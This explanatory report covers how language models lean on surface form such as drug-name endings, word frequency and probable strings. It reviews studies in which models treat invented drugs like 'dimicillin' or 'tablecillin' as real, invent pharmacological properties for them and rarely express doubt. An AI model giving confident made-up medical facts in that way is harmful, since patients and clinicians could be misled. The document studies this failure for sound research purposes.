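# Surface-Form Heuristics in Language Models and Their Failures in Medicine, Law and Other High-Stakes Settings

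## Surface form, meaning and tokens: the background

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. It can often reach the right answer from the form of the words, such as a familiar ending, a spelling or a stock phrase. When it does so without using what the words mean or the fact that makes the answer right, it relies on a surface-form heuristic. These heuristics usually work well in medicine and law, where names and phrases follow strict conventions, but a mistake in these fields can hurt someone.

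Drug names give the plainest case. A model asked whether dimicillin is effective against a bacterial infection may describe it as an antibiotic, though no such drug exists. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) made up the name for an experiment in *What's in a Name?* by adding the real ending -cillin to a meaningless beginning, and searched the web to make sure no medicine had that name.

Part of the answer is sound. The World Health Organization's *The use of stems in the selection of International Nonproprietary Names (INN)* (2009) lists the word parts that mark a drug's class and reserves -cillin for antibiotics derived from 6-aminopenicillanic acid, the chemical core of the penicillins. A pharmacist seeing the name for the first time would guess the same class. But no infection responds to dimicillin, no trial has tested it and it has no correct dose, so any part of the answer that depends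 on a real drug is wrong. A good answer would report what the ending suggests and add that no drug of that name seems to exist.

If the question were about ampicillin instead, the same reply would be true, because ampicillin is a penicillin. But the reply alone doesn't show whether the model relied on facts about ampicillin learned in training or on the last six letters of the name. Form is often a good guide, so the important questions are when relying on it is a mistake and how anyone would notice.

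### How a model learns from text

Training begins with an enormous collection of text, which a program called a tokeniser cuts into units called tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. The training procedure then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, or loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

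With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to the next position. Later stages of training turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions, but it still produces answers one token at a time.

That formula has no term for truth or for the kind of evidence behind a prediction. Suppose a training sentence reads "Ampicillin treats bacterial infections". A model can predict "bacterial" because it has linked that word to ampicillin or to names ending in -cillin. If both links give "bacterial" the same probability, the loss is the same.

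A token is often a whole word or a fragment of one. Most tokenisers build their vocabulary from the letter sequences that occur most often in a large sample of text, so a common word such as "doctor" is usually a single token, while a rare drug name is split into several. For illustration, one tokeniser might cut dimicillin into "dim", "ic" and "illin", and another into "dimi" and "cillin". The model receives a number for each piece instead of its letters. An awkward cut could in principle hide an ending that a human reader would notice, but Mo and colleagues found no significant link between where the cuts fall and how strongly the ending influences a model's answers.

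Features of form such as affixes and spelling can serve as cues. An affix is a word part that many words share, such as -cillin, and it usually carries some meaning. Spelling can be informative even without an affix. WHO asks for drug names to use "f" instead of "ph", "t" instead of "th" and "i" instead of "y" so that they can be pronounced in many languages. As a result, an unfamiliar string can look like a drug name even when the reader doesn't recognize a meaning in any part of it.

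Word frequency affects how many chances a model has to learn facts about a subject. A household painkiller appears in a vast number of training sentences, while an abandoned cancer drug appears in only a handful. Frequency also shapes the prior, which is how probable an answer is before the model takes the particular question into account. Phrasing is another cue. "Is dimicillin effective and appropriate for treating pneumonia?" has the form of a question about a medicine, whatever word replaces "dimicillin".

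### Drug names that carry their class by design

In ordinary words, the link between an ending and a meaning comes from history and is often loose, but in drug names a committee creates it. An international nonproprietary name (INN), or generic name, is the public name of an active substance, as opposed to a brand name. A company applies for an INN, a panel of experts agrees on a name, and WHO publishes it as a proposal. Anyone then has four months to comment or formally object. If nobody objects, the name becomes the recommended INN.

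Whenever possible, the name must include the word part that marks the substance's pharmacological group. WHO explains that this shared part lets a doctor or pharmacist who has never met the substance recognise that it belongs with others of similar activity. In 1993 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, endorsed a resolution against using these word parts in trade marks, reasoning that confusion over names could endanger patients, and WHO's guidance follows that rule. WHO still maintains the list of word parts, and its *INN Stem Book Addendum 202602-2024* (2026) supplements the 2024 edition.

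WHO calls the part of a drug name shared across a class the "stem", but Mo and colleagues use that word for the other part. The rest of this report follows their usage, so the affix is the part that signals the class (-cillin), and the stem is the part particular to one drug (ampi- in ampicillin). "Affix" is also more accurate than "ending", because some of these parts come at the front of the name, as cef- does in a large family of antibiotics.

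The drug naming system gives a language model unusually clean training examples, in which the same affix repeatedly appears with the same pharmacology. Inferring a drug's class from its affix is not a defect in itself, because WHO designed the names for that purpose, and a model that ignored -cillin would do worse on real drugs.

### Good cues with exceptions

The cue sometimes fails even in a system this orderly. The affix -olol marks beta-blockers, drugs that block certain receptors for adrenaline and so slow the heart. WHO's 2009 list gives more than 90 names in which -olol has that meaning, including propranolol, atenolol and metoprolol. It also gives one exception, stanozolol, which is an anabolic steroid. Someone who applied the rule "-olol means beta-blocker" to every -olol name on the list would be right about 99% of the time but wrong about stanozolol, because nothing in its spelling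 distinguishes it as an exception.

Other affixes are less reliable. WHO defines -pamide as marking a group of diuretics, but the same list has seven names that fit the definition and two that do not, including chlorpropamide, which lowers blood sugar. Some affixes also contain others. The ending -prazole marks ulcer drugs and -piprazole marks drugs that act on the mind, but every name ending in -piprazole also ends in -prazole. WHO discourages further use of -piprazole because of this conflict. One therefore has to learn separately how reliable each ending is.

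The general theory of such failures comes from work on neural networks, which include language models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. One of its examples is a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions, while learning little about the disease itself.

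They show the mechanism in a toy experiment. A small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways, by using the shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or the position. All three rules give the right answer on new pictures with the same arrangement, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network uses. When the experimenters moved the shapes, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using position.

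A test on ordinary drug names has the same weakness. A random sample of ten names from WHO's -olol list will omit stanozolol about nine times in ten. When it does, a model that relies only on the ending gets the same perfect score as one that has learned the facts about each drug. To tell the two models apart, the tester has to find or make up names whose endings conflict with the facts.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gave an early demonstration of surface-form heuristics in language, now mainly of historical interest. It used the HANS test to examine four models that judged whether one sentence implies another. The models tended to treat the second sentence as implied whenever it reused the words of the first, as if "The judge called the lawyer" implied "The lawyer called the judge". On cases where that rule gives the wrong answer, they mostly scored under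 10%, while random guessing would score 50%.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network that takes a shortcut does generalise, but in a direction nobody intended. The model that describes dimicillin as an antibiotic has successfully applied a pattern to a new word. The result is still a generalisation failure in the sense used here, meaning an error that appears when the usual link between cue and answer no longer holds.

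Their definition needs care with drug names because it presupposes an intended solution, and they grant that what counts as intended depends on the observer. Hardly anyone would say that a program that recognises cows by the pasture behind them, another of their examples, has found the intended solution. With -cillin, it depends on the question. The affix is the intended evidence for "Which class does this name suggest?", but answering "Does this drug exist?" or "Is it safe with my other tablets?" requires facts about the particular substance. Relying on the affix is a legitimate inference for the first question and a shortcut for the other two, and a model can do both within a single answer.

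### Use, error and disclosure

Research on surface form bears on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the model uses a surface cue, whether using it causes errors, and whether a reader can tell from the answer that it is a guess. Answering yes to one does not answer the other two.

To find out whether a model uses a cue, researchers change the cue, hold the rest as constant as they can, and see whether the answer changes. Mo and colleagues compared names like dimicillin with names like dimiglimto, which has the same stem but a meaningless ending. The models they tested were generally more likely to treat the names with a real affix as drugs, so the affix had an effect. That alone is not evidence of harm, because a model can correctly tell a patient what kind of drug ampicillin is whether it relies on the affix or on knowledge of the drug itself.

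Finding errors means checking answers against facts in cases where the cue is misleading or incomplete. The drug name antazoline contains an incomplete cue. WHO defines the affix -azoline as covering both antihistamines and drugs that narrow blood vessels locally, so the affix alone doesn't identify antazoline as an antihistamine. Asked whether antazoline helps with allergic conjunctivitis, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small model whose training text is open to inspection, described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels. Mo and colleagues trace the mistake to a confusion with naphazoline, a related drug that does narrow blood vessels. They chose the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

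An error can do less damage when the model's wording shows that it is guessing, because the reader then knows to check the answer. Mo and colleagues took the replies that accepted an invented drug as real and counted how many expressed any uncertainty about it. For names with a real affix, 1.8% of these replies from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, expressed uncertainty, compared with 27.1% from OLMo. A second language model labelled the replies, and the researchers found three ambiguous cases among the 90 judgments they checked by hand.

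OLMo also expressed uncertainty in 28.3% of its replies about real drugs, so its figure is less reassuring than it looks beside the other. Once OLMo has accepted a name, a hedge in its answer is almost no evidence of whether the drug exists.

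## Why next-word prediction favours surface form

Next-word prediction favours surface form both during training and when a model answers questions. During training, a familiar drug-name ending lets the model improve its predictions about many drugs at once. When it answers a question, the model is biased towards common wordings over rare ones, even on tasks where how common a wording is has no bearing on whether it is correct.

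### What training rewards

Suppose that 95% of the drugs with a certain ending treat bacterial infections. The training text mentions each drug equally often, and at each mention the model has to predict whether the next word is "bacterial" or something else. A model that ignores the ending and gives each option a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 every time. A model that always gives "bacterial" 0.95 has an average loss of

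0.95 × (−log 0.95) + 0.05 × (−log 0.05) ≈ 0.20

Loss here is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A loss of one nat means the model gave the actual token a probability of 1/e, or about 0.37. The ending removes about 0.49 nats, or about 70% of the loss, before the model has learned anything about any individual drug.

Learning which drugs are the exceptions would remove most of the remaining 0.20 nats of loss. But the model has to learn each exception from sentences that mention that drug, while a sentence about any drug with the ending helps to teach the rule. When the model gives the rule's answer a probability of 95%, the loss is about 0.05 nats on a regular drug and 3.0 on an exception. Each sentence about an exception therefore produces a large correction, but a rarely mentioned drug gets few of them.

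Larger models seem to learn rare material better. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed examples of an unusual task into ordinary training text at chosen frequencies, then trained models of several sizes on the mixtures. The larger models learned the task even when it was rare, and the smaller ones did not. The experiment used artificial tasks, so it did not measure how well models learn drug facts, but it suggests that a small model will tend to learn the rule but not the exceptions.

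The loss doesn't favour overconfidence, though. If the model gave "bacterial" 99.9% instead of 95%, its average loss would rise to 0.35 nats, because the loss on the exceptions would be much larger. So the loss alone can't easily explain why models described invented drugs with so little hedging in the experiment by Mo and colleagues. One possible source is the last step of producing an answer, where a program that always prints the most probable word would print "bacterial" without showing that the model gave it only 95%.

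### Why probable answers have a head start

A language model also assigns a probability to any whole string by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences. Under such a distribution, "their names were changed" is more probable than "their names were chanted", regardless of which phrase a particular document contains.

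In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this property (autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it). They infer a system's likely quirks from the job it developed to do, much as biologists trace human back pain to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. They predict that a model will do better on tasks that are common in text than on equally simple rare ones, and better when the right answer is a probable string. They expect a probable input to help too, but less. They predict these effects even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability is irrelevant.

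The argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the input, and the second is the prior. For example, a shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq". If a model computed the fit perfectly, "changed" would have a fit of zero for the input "punagrq", so the product would be zero whatever the prior. But neural networks rarely produce exact zeros, so the wrong answer usually has a small positive fit, which the prior multiplies.

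Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let "chanted" fit the input at 0.9 and "changed" at only 0.01, but let "changed" be 200 times likelier beforehand. Then the probability of the wrong answer is

(0.01 × 200) / (0.01 × 200 + 0.9 × 1) = 2 / 2.9 ≈ 0.69

A program that always picks the more likely of the two words would be wrong every time, even though the evidence favours the right word by 90 to 1. If more training on the cipher reduced the fit of "changed" to 0.001, its probability would drop to 0.18 and the program would pick the right word. The theory therefore predicts that the prior will cause the most errors on rare tasks, where the model has had little training.

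This is a claim about behaviour. McCoy and colleagues state that a model need not compute a fit and a prior as separate quantities. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places the argument at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. A Bayesian description can be useful at that level even if the system only roughly approximates it, but it doesn't specify the system's internal steps.

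Priors also distort tests that score a model by the probability it gives to each answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) explains that a model may divide its probability between "computer" and "PC", so that each gets a lower probability than a wrong answer with only one usual wording. A model could likewise divide its probability between "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", two names for the same painkiller. A low probability for the right string is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact. The paper's correction compares each answer's probability after the question with its probability after a generic prompt for that kind of task, and it improved the multiple-choice results of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models.

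### The tests on GPT-4 and its contemporaries

To test the theory, McCoy and colleagues needed tasks with a single right answer and a way to change how probable that answer was. Their high-probability set was 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the medium-probability set, they used another language model to swap in unlikely but grammatical words of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They shuffled those words to make the low-probability set. They then altered the sentences in various ways and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to recover the originals. One alteration was Pig Latin, a children's game in which players move the opening consonants of each word to its end and add "-ay".

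| GPT-4's task | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Putting a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Turning Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Moving each "a", "an" or "the" back one word | 83% | 2% |
| Joining initials into a word (common or rare words) | 76% | 67% |

The 13% in the cipher result comes from shuffled sentences, which are ungrammatical as well as improbable, so it may not reflect improbability alone. A stricter test replaced one word of an ordinary sentence with an unlikely word that kept the sentence grammatical. Both models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. For example, when given the cipher text for "their names were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted".

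Both models spelled more than 99% of 1,000 single-token words correctly, so unfamiliarity with letters doesn't explain these failures. Task difficulty doesn't explain why the models did better on common tasks, either. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but 2% with a shift of two, which appears far less often in text. Sorting provided a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on alphabetical sorting and 32% on reverse alphabetical sorting. For numbers, where text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, it scored 82% and 80%.

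When GPT-4 could barely decode a cipher, it sometimes produced famous quotations. It decoded one message with a shift of 10 as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The Bayesian account predicts that when a model can barely distinguish how well different answers fit the input, its output depends mainly on their prior probability.

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The probability of the answer had a statistically significant effect in all but two combinations of model and task. Gemini scored zero on the cipher in every condition, so no effect could appear, but Claude 3 is a real exception because it showed no clear effect on the acronym task. The probability of the input had little effect on most tasks but a large one when the models had to give a public figure's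 birthday, because the date can't be worked out from the name. Questions about a drug's dose or interactions resemble the birthday task more than the cipher, so the frequency of drug names in training data is important.

These tests support the predictions but don't isolate next-word prediction as the cause. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how probable a string is, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. Their analysis also leaves out the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

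### Does the effect persist in reasoning models?

Newer systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can apply a rule letter by letter. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model of this kind. The model did much better than GPT-4 on the cipher, but its accuracy still fell from 92% on the most probable answers to 47% on the least probable.

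The gap between o1's performance on common and rare tasks nearly vanished at first, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i". Scores near 100% can also hide a difference in difficulty. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% using first letters and 99.9% using second letters, but it used far more hidden reasoning tokens for the second task, a sign that it was harder.

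Both sets of results are now dated, but 2025 studies using altered puzzles found related failures in later reasoning models. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared well-known puzzles with versions changed to have different answers. In one pair, the change turns the answer from "no" to "yes". All the models, including the newest reasoning models of the time, did significantly worse on the altered puzzles, and a manual analysis attributed most of the failures to memorised web text. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the same pattern in eleven leading models, with only marginal improvement in the newer ones.

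In Bayesian terms, the familiar solution has a high prior, and the changed wording supplies too little evidence to overturn it. But the puzzles can't confirm this explanation, because the altered input also looks like the original, so a model might fail either because it favours the common answer or because it misreads the unfamiliar question.

The 2026 evidence is mixed and even less direct. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure programming languages, the best score was 11.2%, even when the model had the documentation in its prompt and could run and correct its program. This gap may not be due to rarity alone, because the languages were deliberately designed to be awkward. Scores also weren't consistently lower in the rarer of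 the five languages. The best score was in Befunge-98, which has 86 public code repositories, while the best score in Brainfuck, which has 2,028, was 6.2%.

By contrast, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that accuracy on five letter-counting items across six models rose from 80.3% with reasoning switched off to 99.3% with high reasoning. No model did worse on any item with reasoning on, and two Claude models scored 100% either way. Letter counting has improved considerably since GPT-4, which Ku and colleagues report counted a list of letters correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29. However, the 2026 experiment did not compare common answers with rare ones, so although it shows that reasoning nearly eliminates errors on an easy task, it does not show that models have stopped favouring probable answers.

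The effect persisted in the first generation of reasoning models, and something like it appeared in their successors in 2025. It is unclear whether the models of 2026 still show a gap like o1's on the cipher. A fair repeat of the test would need items hard enough to cause errors, or a count of reasoning tokens alongside the scores.

### Can form alone yield meaning?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a much stronger claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which concerns things outside language. They argue that the system cannot learn this relation because its training data contains only form.

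The best-known illustration in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) has two people stranded on separate islands, exchanging messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, without ever seeing the islands. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other person reports an attacking bear and asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

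One reply is that text contains more information about the world than this account suggests. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues examined this mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They considered a learner that can find out from text whether two expressions have the same value, as it might from the tests that programmers write into code. The learner can reproduce such relations of meaning if every expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs, but the problem can become impossible for any algorithm if values depend on context. The first finding gives some support to the reply, and the second gives some to the original account because context matters constantly in ordinary language.

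Li, Hopkins and colleagues replied with an experiment in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal state. When they altered that state to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. So a system trained on sequences of symbols can build a working model of what produced them, at least in a small domain with strict rules.

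Other replies dispute the definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. For "antibiotic", these would include bacteria, infection and resistance. They argue that only a model's internal states can show whether it has captured such relations. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), point out that people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about, because their use of the name is linked to that person through a chain of earlier uses. The words in training text have such histories too, and that may be enough for a model's words to refer.

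Evidence of surface-form heuristics does not by itself settle this dispute. When a model calls dimicillin, a drug that doesn't exist, an antibiotic, Bender and Koller can cite this as fluent text that refers to nothing. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that the model has placed the name among the right concepts, as a pharmacist would. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, only "ampicillin" has a history that leads back to a drug, so the two names would differ even if a model processed them identically.

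The evidence can help with the narrower question of whether a correct answer about ampicillin depended on facts about ampicillin. Surface-form errors can't establish that no system could learn meaning from form. Improvements in current assistants can't refute Bender and Koller's argument, because it concerns a learner trained only on text, and the later training of assistants often includes human ratings or checks on whether an answer is right.

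### What the theory leaves open

The Bayesian argument predicts the direction of an effect but not its size. Calculating an error rate would require the fit and the prior for every plausible answer, and the factor of 200 in the worked example was made up. McCoy and colleagues had to use GPT-2, an older model, to estimate how probable their sentences were. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on one task and 81 on another when the answers went from probable to improbable.

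Rare words have similarly uneven effects in grammar. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested how well models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones as the words became rarer. When base models, which have had no assistant training, answered yes or no about one type of passive sentence, their average accuracy fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest. On another construction, where the test compared the probabilities that base models gave to the sentences, accuracy was almost unchanged, at 73.8% and 74.1%. *FreqBLiMP* cautions that such drops may not purely reflect a loss of grammatical knowledge, since a rare word may also fit a construction less naturally.

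The theory also does not predict which cue a model will use. When OLMo misdescribed antazoline, it could have relied on the ambiguous ending -azoline, on the resemblance to naphazoline, or on phrases that often accompany either drug. Any of these can reduce the loss, and which one reduces it most depends on the training text and on what the model has already learned.

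## Experiments with invented words, drugs and species

When a model answers a question about a real drug such as antazoline, it may draw on the ending of the name, on a similar name or on facts about antazoline itself. For an invented word, there are no such facts. If the string "dimicillin" never appeared in a model's training data, whatever the model writes about dimicillin has to come from the form of the name and the rest of the question.

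The question can have a large effect, because a model might accept the name on the strength of the phrasing and make no use of -cillin. To measure what the affix adds, experimenters ask the same question about a nonsense name and compare:

affix effect = P(model accepts a name with a real affix) − P(model accepts a nonsense name)

A model can have a smaller affix effect than another and still make more mistakes. A model that accepts 90% of names with a real affix and 20% of nonsense names has an affix effect of 0.7, while one that accepts 95% of both has an affix effect of zero.

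A search can establish that no drug is called dimicillin, but the name is only a few letters away from ampicillin, so a model may treat it as a misspelling or another name for a real drug. A model's answer about an invented word therefore cannot come from knowledge of the thing named, but it may still draw on knowledge of real things with similar names.

### Word endings in ordinary language

Linguists used this method on children long before language models existed. In the wug test, a child sees a picture of one wug, then a picture of two, and has to supply the plural. A child who answers "wugs" must have learned a pattern, because the word is new. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2026) gave language models a new version of the test. A language's number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than its grammatical complexity did, which fits the idea that models learn patterns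 best where they have the most text. Mo and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models extend word patterns to words they have not memorised.

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied what kind of pattern a model learns. They made up 50 adjectives for each of four endings, including "friquish" and "cormasive". For each adjective, they tested whether GPT-J, an older model whose training text is public, gave a higher probability to the noun ending in -ness or the one ending in -ity. Adjectives in -ish reliably take -ness, as in "selfishness", but adjectives in -ive can take either.

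For comparison, the researchers fitted two much simpler programs to word pairs from the same training text. One works out rules and applies the most reliable rule that fits the new word. The other stores every example and picks the noun ending whose examples most resemble the new word. The two can produce different nouns, as with the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule program produces "pepulativity", because its most reliable rule is that adjectives in -tive take -ity. A resemblance program that counts every occurrence produces "pepulativeness", because one of the most similar words is "manipulative", and the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J also produced "pepulativeness".

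This resemblance program agreed with GPT-J 70% of the time on the -ous adjectives, compared with 66% for the better of two rule programs. On the -ive adjectives the figures were 69% and 66%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-J was also more confident about nouns it had seen often, even those formed from the very regular -ish adjectives, whereas a rule would treat every word alike. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy with stored examples and uses no rules. However, a model that learned a rule and also memorised common words might show a similar frequency effect, so the evidence against rules alone is stronger than the evidence against a mixture of rules and memorised words.

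If language models handle drug names the way an older model handled ordinary adjectives, they should interpret an invented name mostly by analogy with the similar names that appear most often in training text. OLMo's confusion of antazoline with naphazoline could be an example, but extending the adjective result to drug names is conjecture.

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers which noun they preferred. A resemblance program that counts each word once, however common it is, matched the majority on 76% of the -ive adjectives and 64% of the -ous adjectives. GPT-J matched on 63% and 50%, and GPT-4 on only 44% and 40%. With 50 words per ending, GPT-4's scores are not clearly below the 50% expected by chance, but they are well below the simple program's. The researchers suggest this is because people consider how many different words follow a pattern, while the models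 give extra weight to words that occur often.

People also tend to find a rare word familiar if they recognise its parts, as with "precancellation". But GPT-J gave slightly lower probabilities to rare words with recognisable parts than to other rare words. So we can't assume that a familiar affix will make an invented word look real to a model.

### When the cue is faint

Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, used weaker cues. They took two Italian experiments in which people judged the meaning of invented words by intuition. In one, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", was closer in meaning. In the other, 60 different people saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. The researchers gave the same items to five language models and counted how often each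 model agreed with individual participants.

When both options were invented, the models agreed with people 48.5% to 58.8% of the time (chance is 50%). Only Minerva, a small model trained mainly on Italian, did significantly better than chance, and only with one of two prompts. FastText, a much simpler program that builds a word's meaning from its overlapping letter sequences, agreed with people 66.3% of the time. When the options were real words, four of the five models beat chance with at least one prompt, and the best, GPT-4o, reached 59.7%, slightly above fastText's 58.1%.

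The participants often disagreed with each other, which makes these scores look less poor. On average, they disagreed about as much as a 71-to-29 split would produce, so even a perfect predictor of the majority answer would match individuals only about 70% of the time. The comparison also favours fastText, because the original experimenters used it to choose which options counted as related. Still, people evidently use a cue in these items that the models made little use of. Chen and colleagues suggest that the way tokenisers split the strings and the small share of Italian in most models' training text may explain this.

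Their result is compatible with a strong effect of drug affixes. The word parts in the Italian items mostly carry loose associations that no one designed, while drug affixes are standardized and repeatedly appear with the same pharmacology. A model could miss the associations in the Italian items and still rely heavily on drug affixes.

### When an instruction conflicts with familiar patterns

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, used invented languages to argue that models can do more than reuse surface patterns. The common label "stochastic parrot" means a language model that only recombines word sequences from its training text. The researchers described the rules of a fictional language in plain English, gave no examples, and asked five models to write in it. The right answers look nothing like ordinary text, so a model that only continued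 familiar patterns should fail.

One set of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. Seeing these pairs in the prompt might be enough to make a model repeat them, so the researchers compared three prompts: one that asked for an ordinary story, one that listed the pairs but still asked for an ordinary story, and one that presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of letter pairs that came from the list was zero, 0.2% and 57% respectively, so listing the pairs had little effect unless the prompt also asked the model to use them. Llama, the only model without assistant training, showed no reliable difference between the second and third prompts.

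A translation task is closer to the problem of drug affixes. One invented system marks past, present and future tense with -qw, -jx and -kz, and the other marks them with -jx, -kz and -qw. A model that copies the endings from one system to the other gets every tense wrong. All five models did better than random strings on this task, and a version of Qwen that writes out its reasoning sometimes matched the answer key exactly. On a harder version, where the answer had to use numerals and punctuation that didn't appear in the prompt, that model had a median similarity score of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero.

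Zimmerman and colleagues describe this work as preliminary and claim only that some models can sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction when familiar patterns conflict with it. Their evidence supports that claim but reveals little about what a model does when nobody warns it against relying on the pattern, which is the usual situation when someone asks about an unfamiliar medicine. The sharp decline on the harder task also suggests that models depend on familiar forms even when they can follow part of the rule.

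### Six hundred fictitious drugs

Mo and colleagues began with the American Medical Association's list of 655 drug-name affixes, which gives a class definition and an example drug for each. They built a matched set around each example. The set for ampicillin contains dimicillin and its nonsense counterpart, dimiglimto. The invented parts match the length of the parts they replace, and the stems appear in neither Wikipedia nor the Merriam-Webster dictionary. They excluded two real drugs with irregular names, which left 653 examples.

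In the multiple-choice task, each model answered "What is dimicillin?" by choosing from the definition that matches the affix, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". For the open-ended task, a language model wrote a natural question about each real drug, and the researchers substituted the invented name. These questions mention a condition that the real drug treats, so they already contain part of a plausible answer. To check whether that mattered, the researchers also asked only "What is dimicillin?" without options, and the affix effect still appeared.

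Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each open-ended reply treated the name as a real medication. On 300 replies that two people had also labelled, it was right 92.3% of the time. The published precision and recall imply 23 mistakes, of which 18 were missed cases and 5 were false alarms. If the label being counted was "treats the drug as real", its counts slightly understate how often models accepted the names.

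The ten models were two Gemini models, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, two versions of OLMo, Qwen2.5-7B and three models with medical training. In both tasks, the models more often gave answers that fitted the affix, or accepted the name as a real drug, when the name contained a real affix than when it was nonsense. An appendix allows a rough estimate of how often three of the smaller models made these errors. In the open-ended task, OLMo treated 39% of the fake names as real and Qwen 36%. In the multiple-choice task, they chose the affix's definition for about 23% and 25% of the fake names, respectively.

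Guessing at random among the four options would also give 25%, so the evidence for an affix effect in these smaller models comes from the comparison with nonsense names. Larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and the Gemini models, chose the affix's definition more often. This makes sense because a model must have learned what -cillin usually means to be misled by it, so knowing more about drug naming can lead to more wrong answers in this task.

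The models with extra medical training did worst in the open-ended task. Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT-o1, both built on Qwen2.5-7B, often accepted real, fake and nonsense names as valid medicines. Meditron3 accepted 71% of the fake names, about twice the rate of the model it came from. It also accepted many nonsense names, so the affix can't explain most of the problem. The extra training may have given the model little reason to doubt a name because questions in medical training material almost always concern real drugs, but the experiment doesn't test this.

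Mo and colleagues also attached real drug affixes to everyday words, as in "tablecillin". The familiar, nonmedical word might have been a clue that the name was a joke or a mistake, but the models still tended to treat such names as real medications and make up pharmacological properties for them. Meditron3 was again the most easily misled, and the OLMo version that reasons before answering was the most cautious.

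### How reliable is the effect?

Testing one invented name per affix could give a misleading result if the stem happened to resemble something else, so Mo and colleagues tested OLMo and Qwen on each affix with ten invented stems. In the multiple-choice task, they subtracted the probability of the most likely alternative from that of the affix's definition. They called an affix stable if the average margin across the ten stems, minus one standard deviation, was above zero. For open-ended questions, the average probability of "yes", minus one standard deviation, had to be above 0.5.

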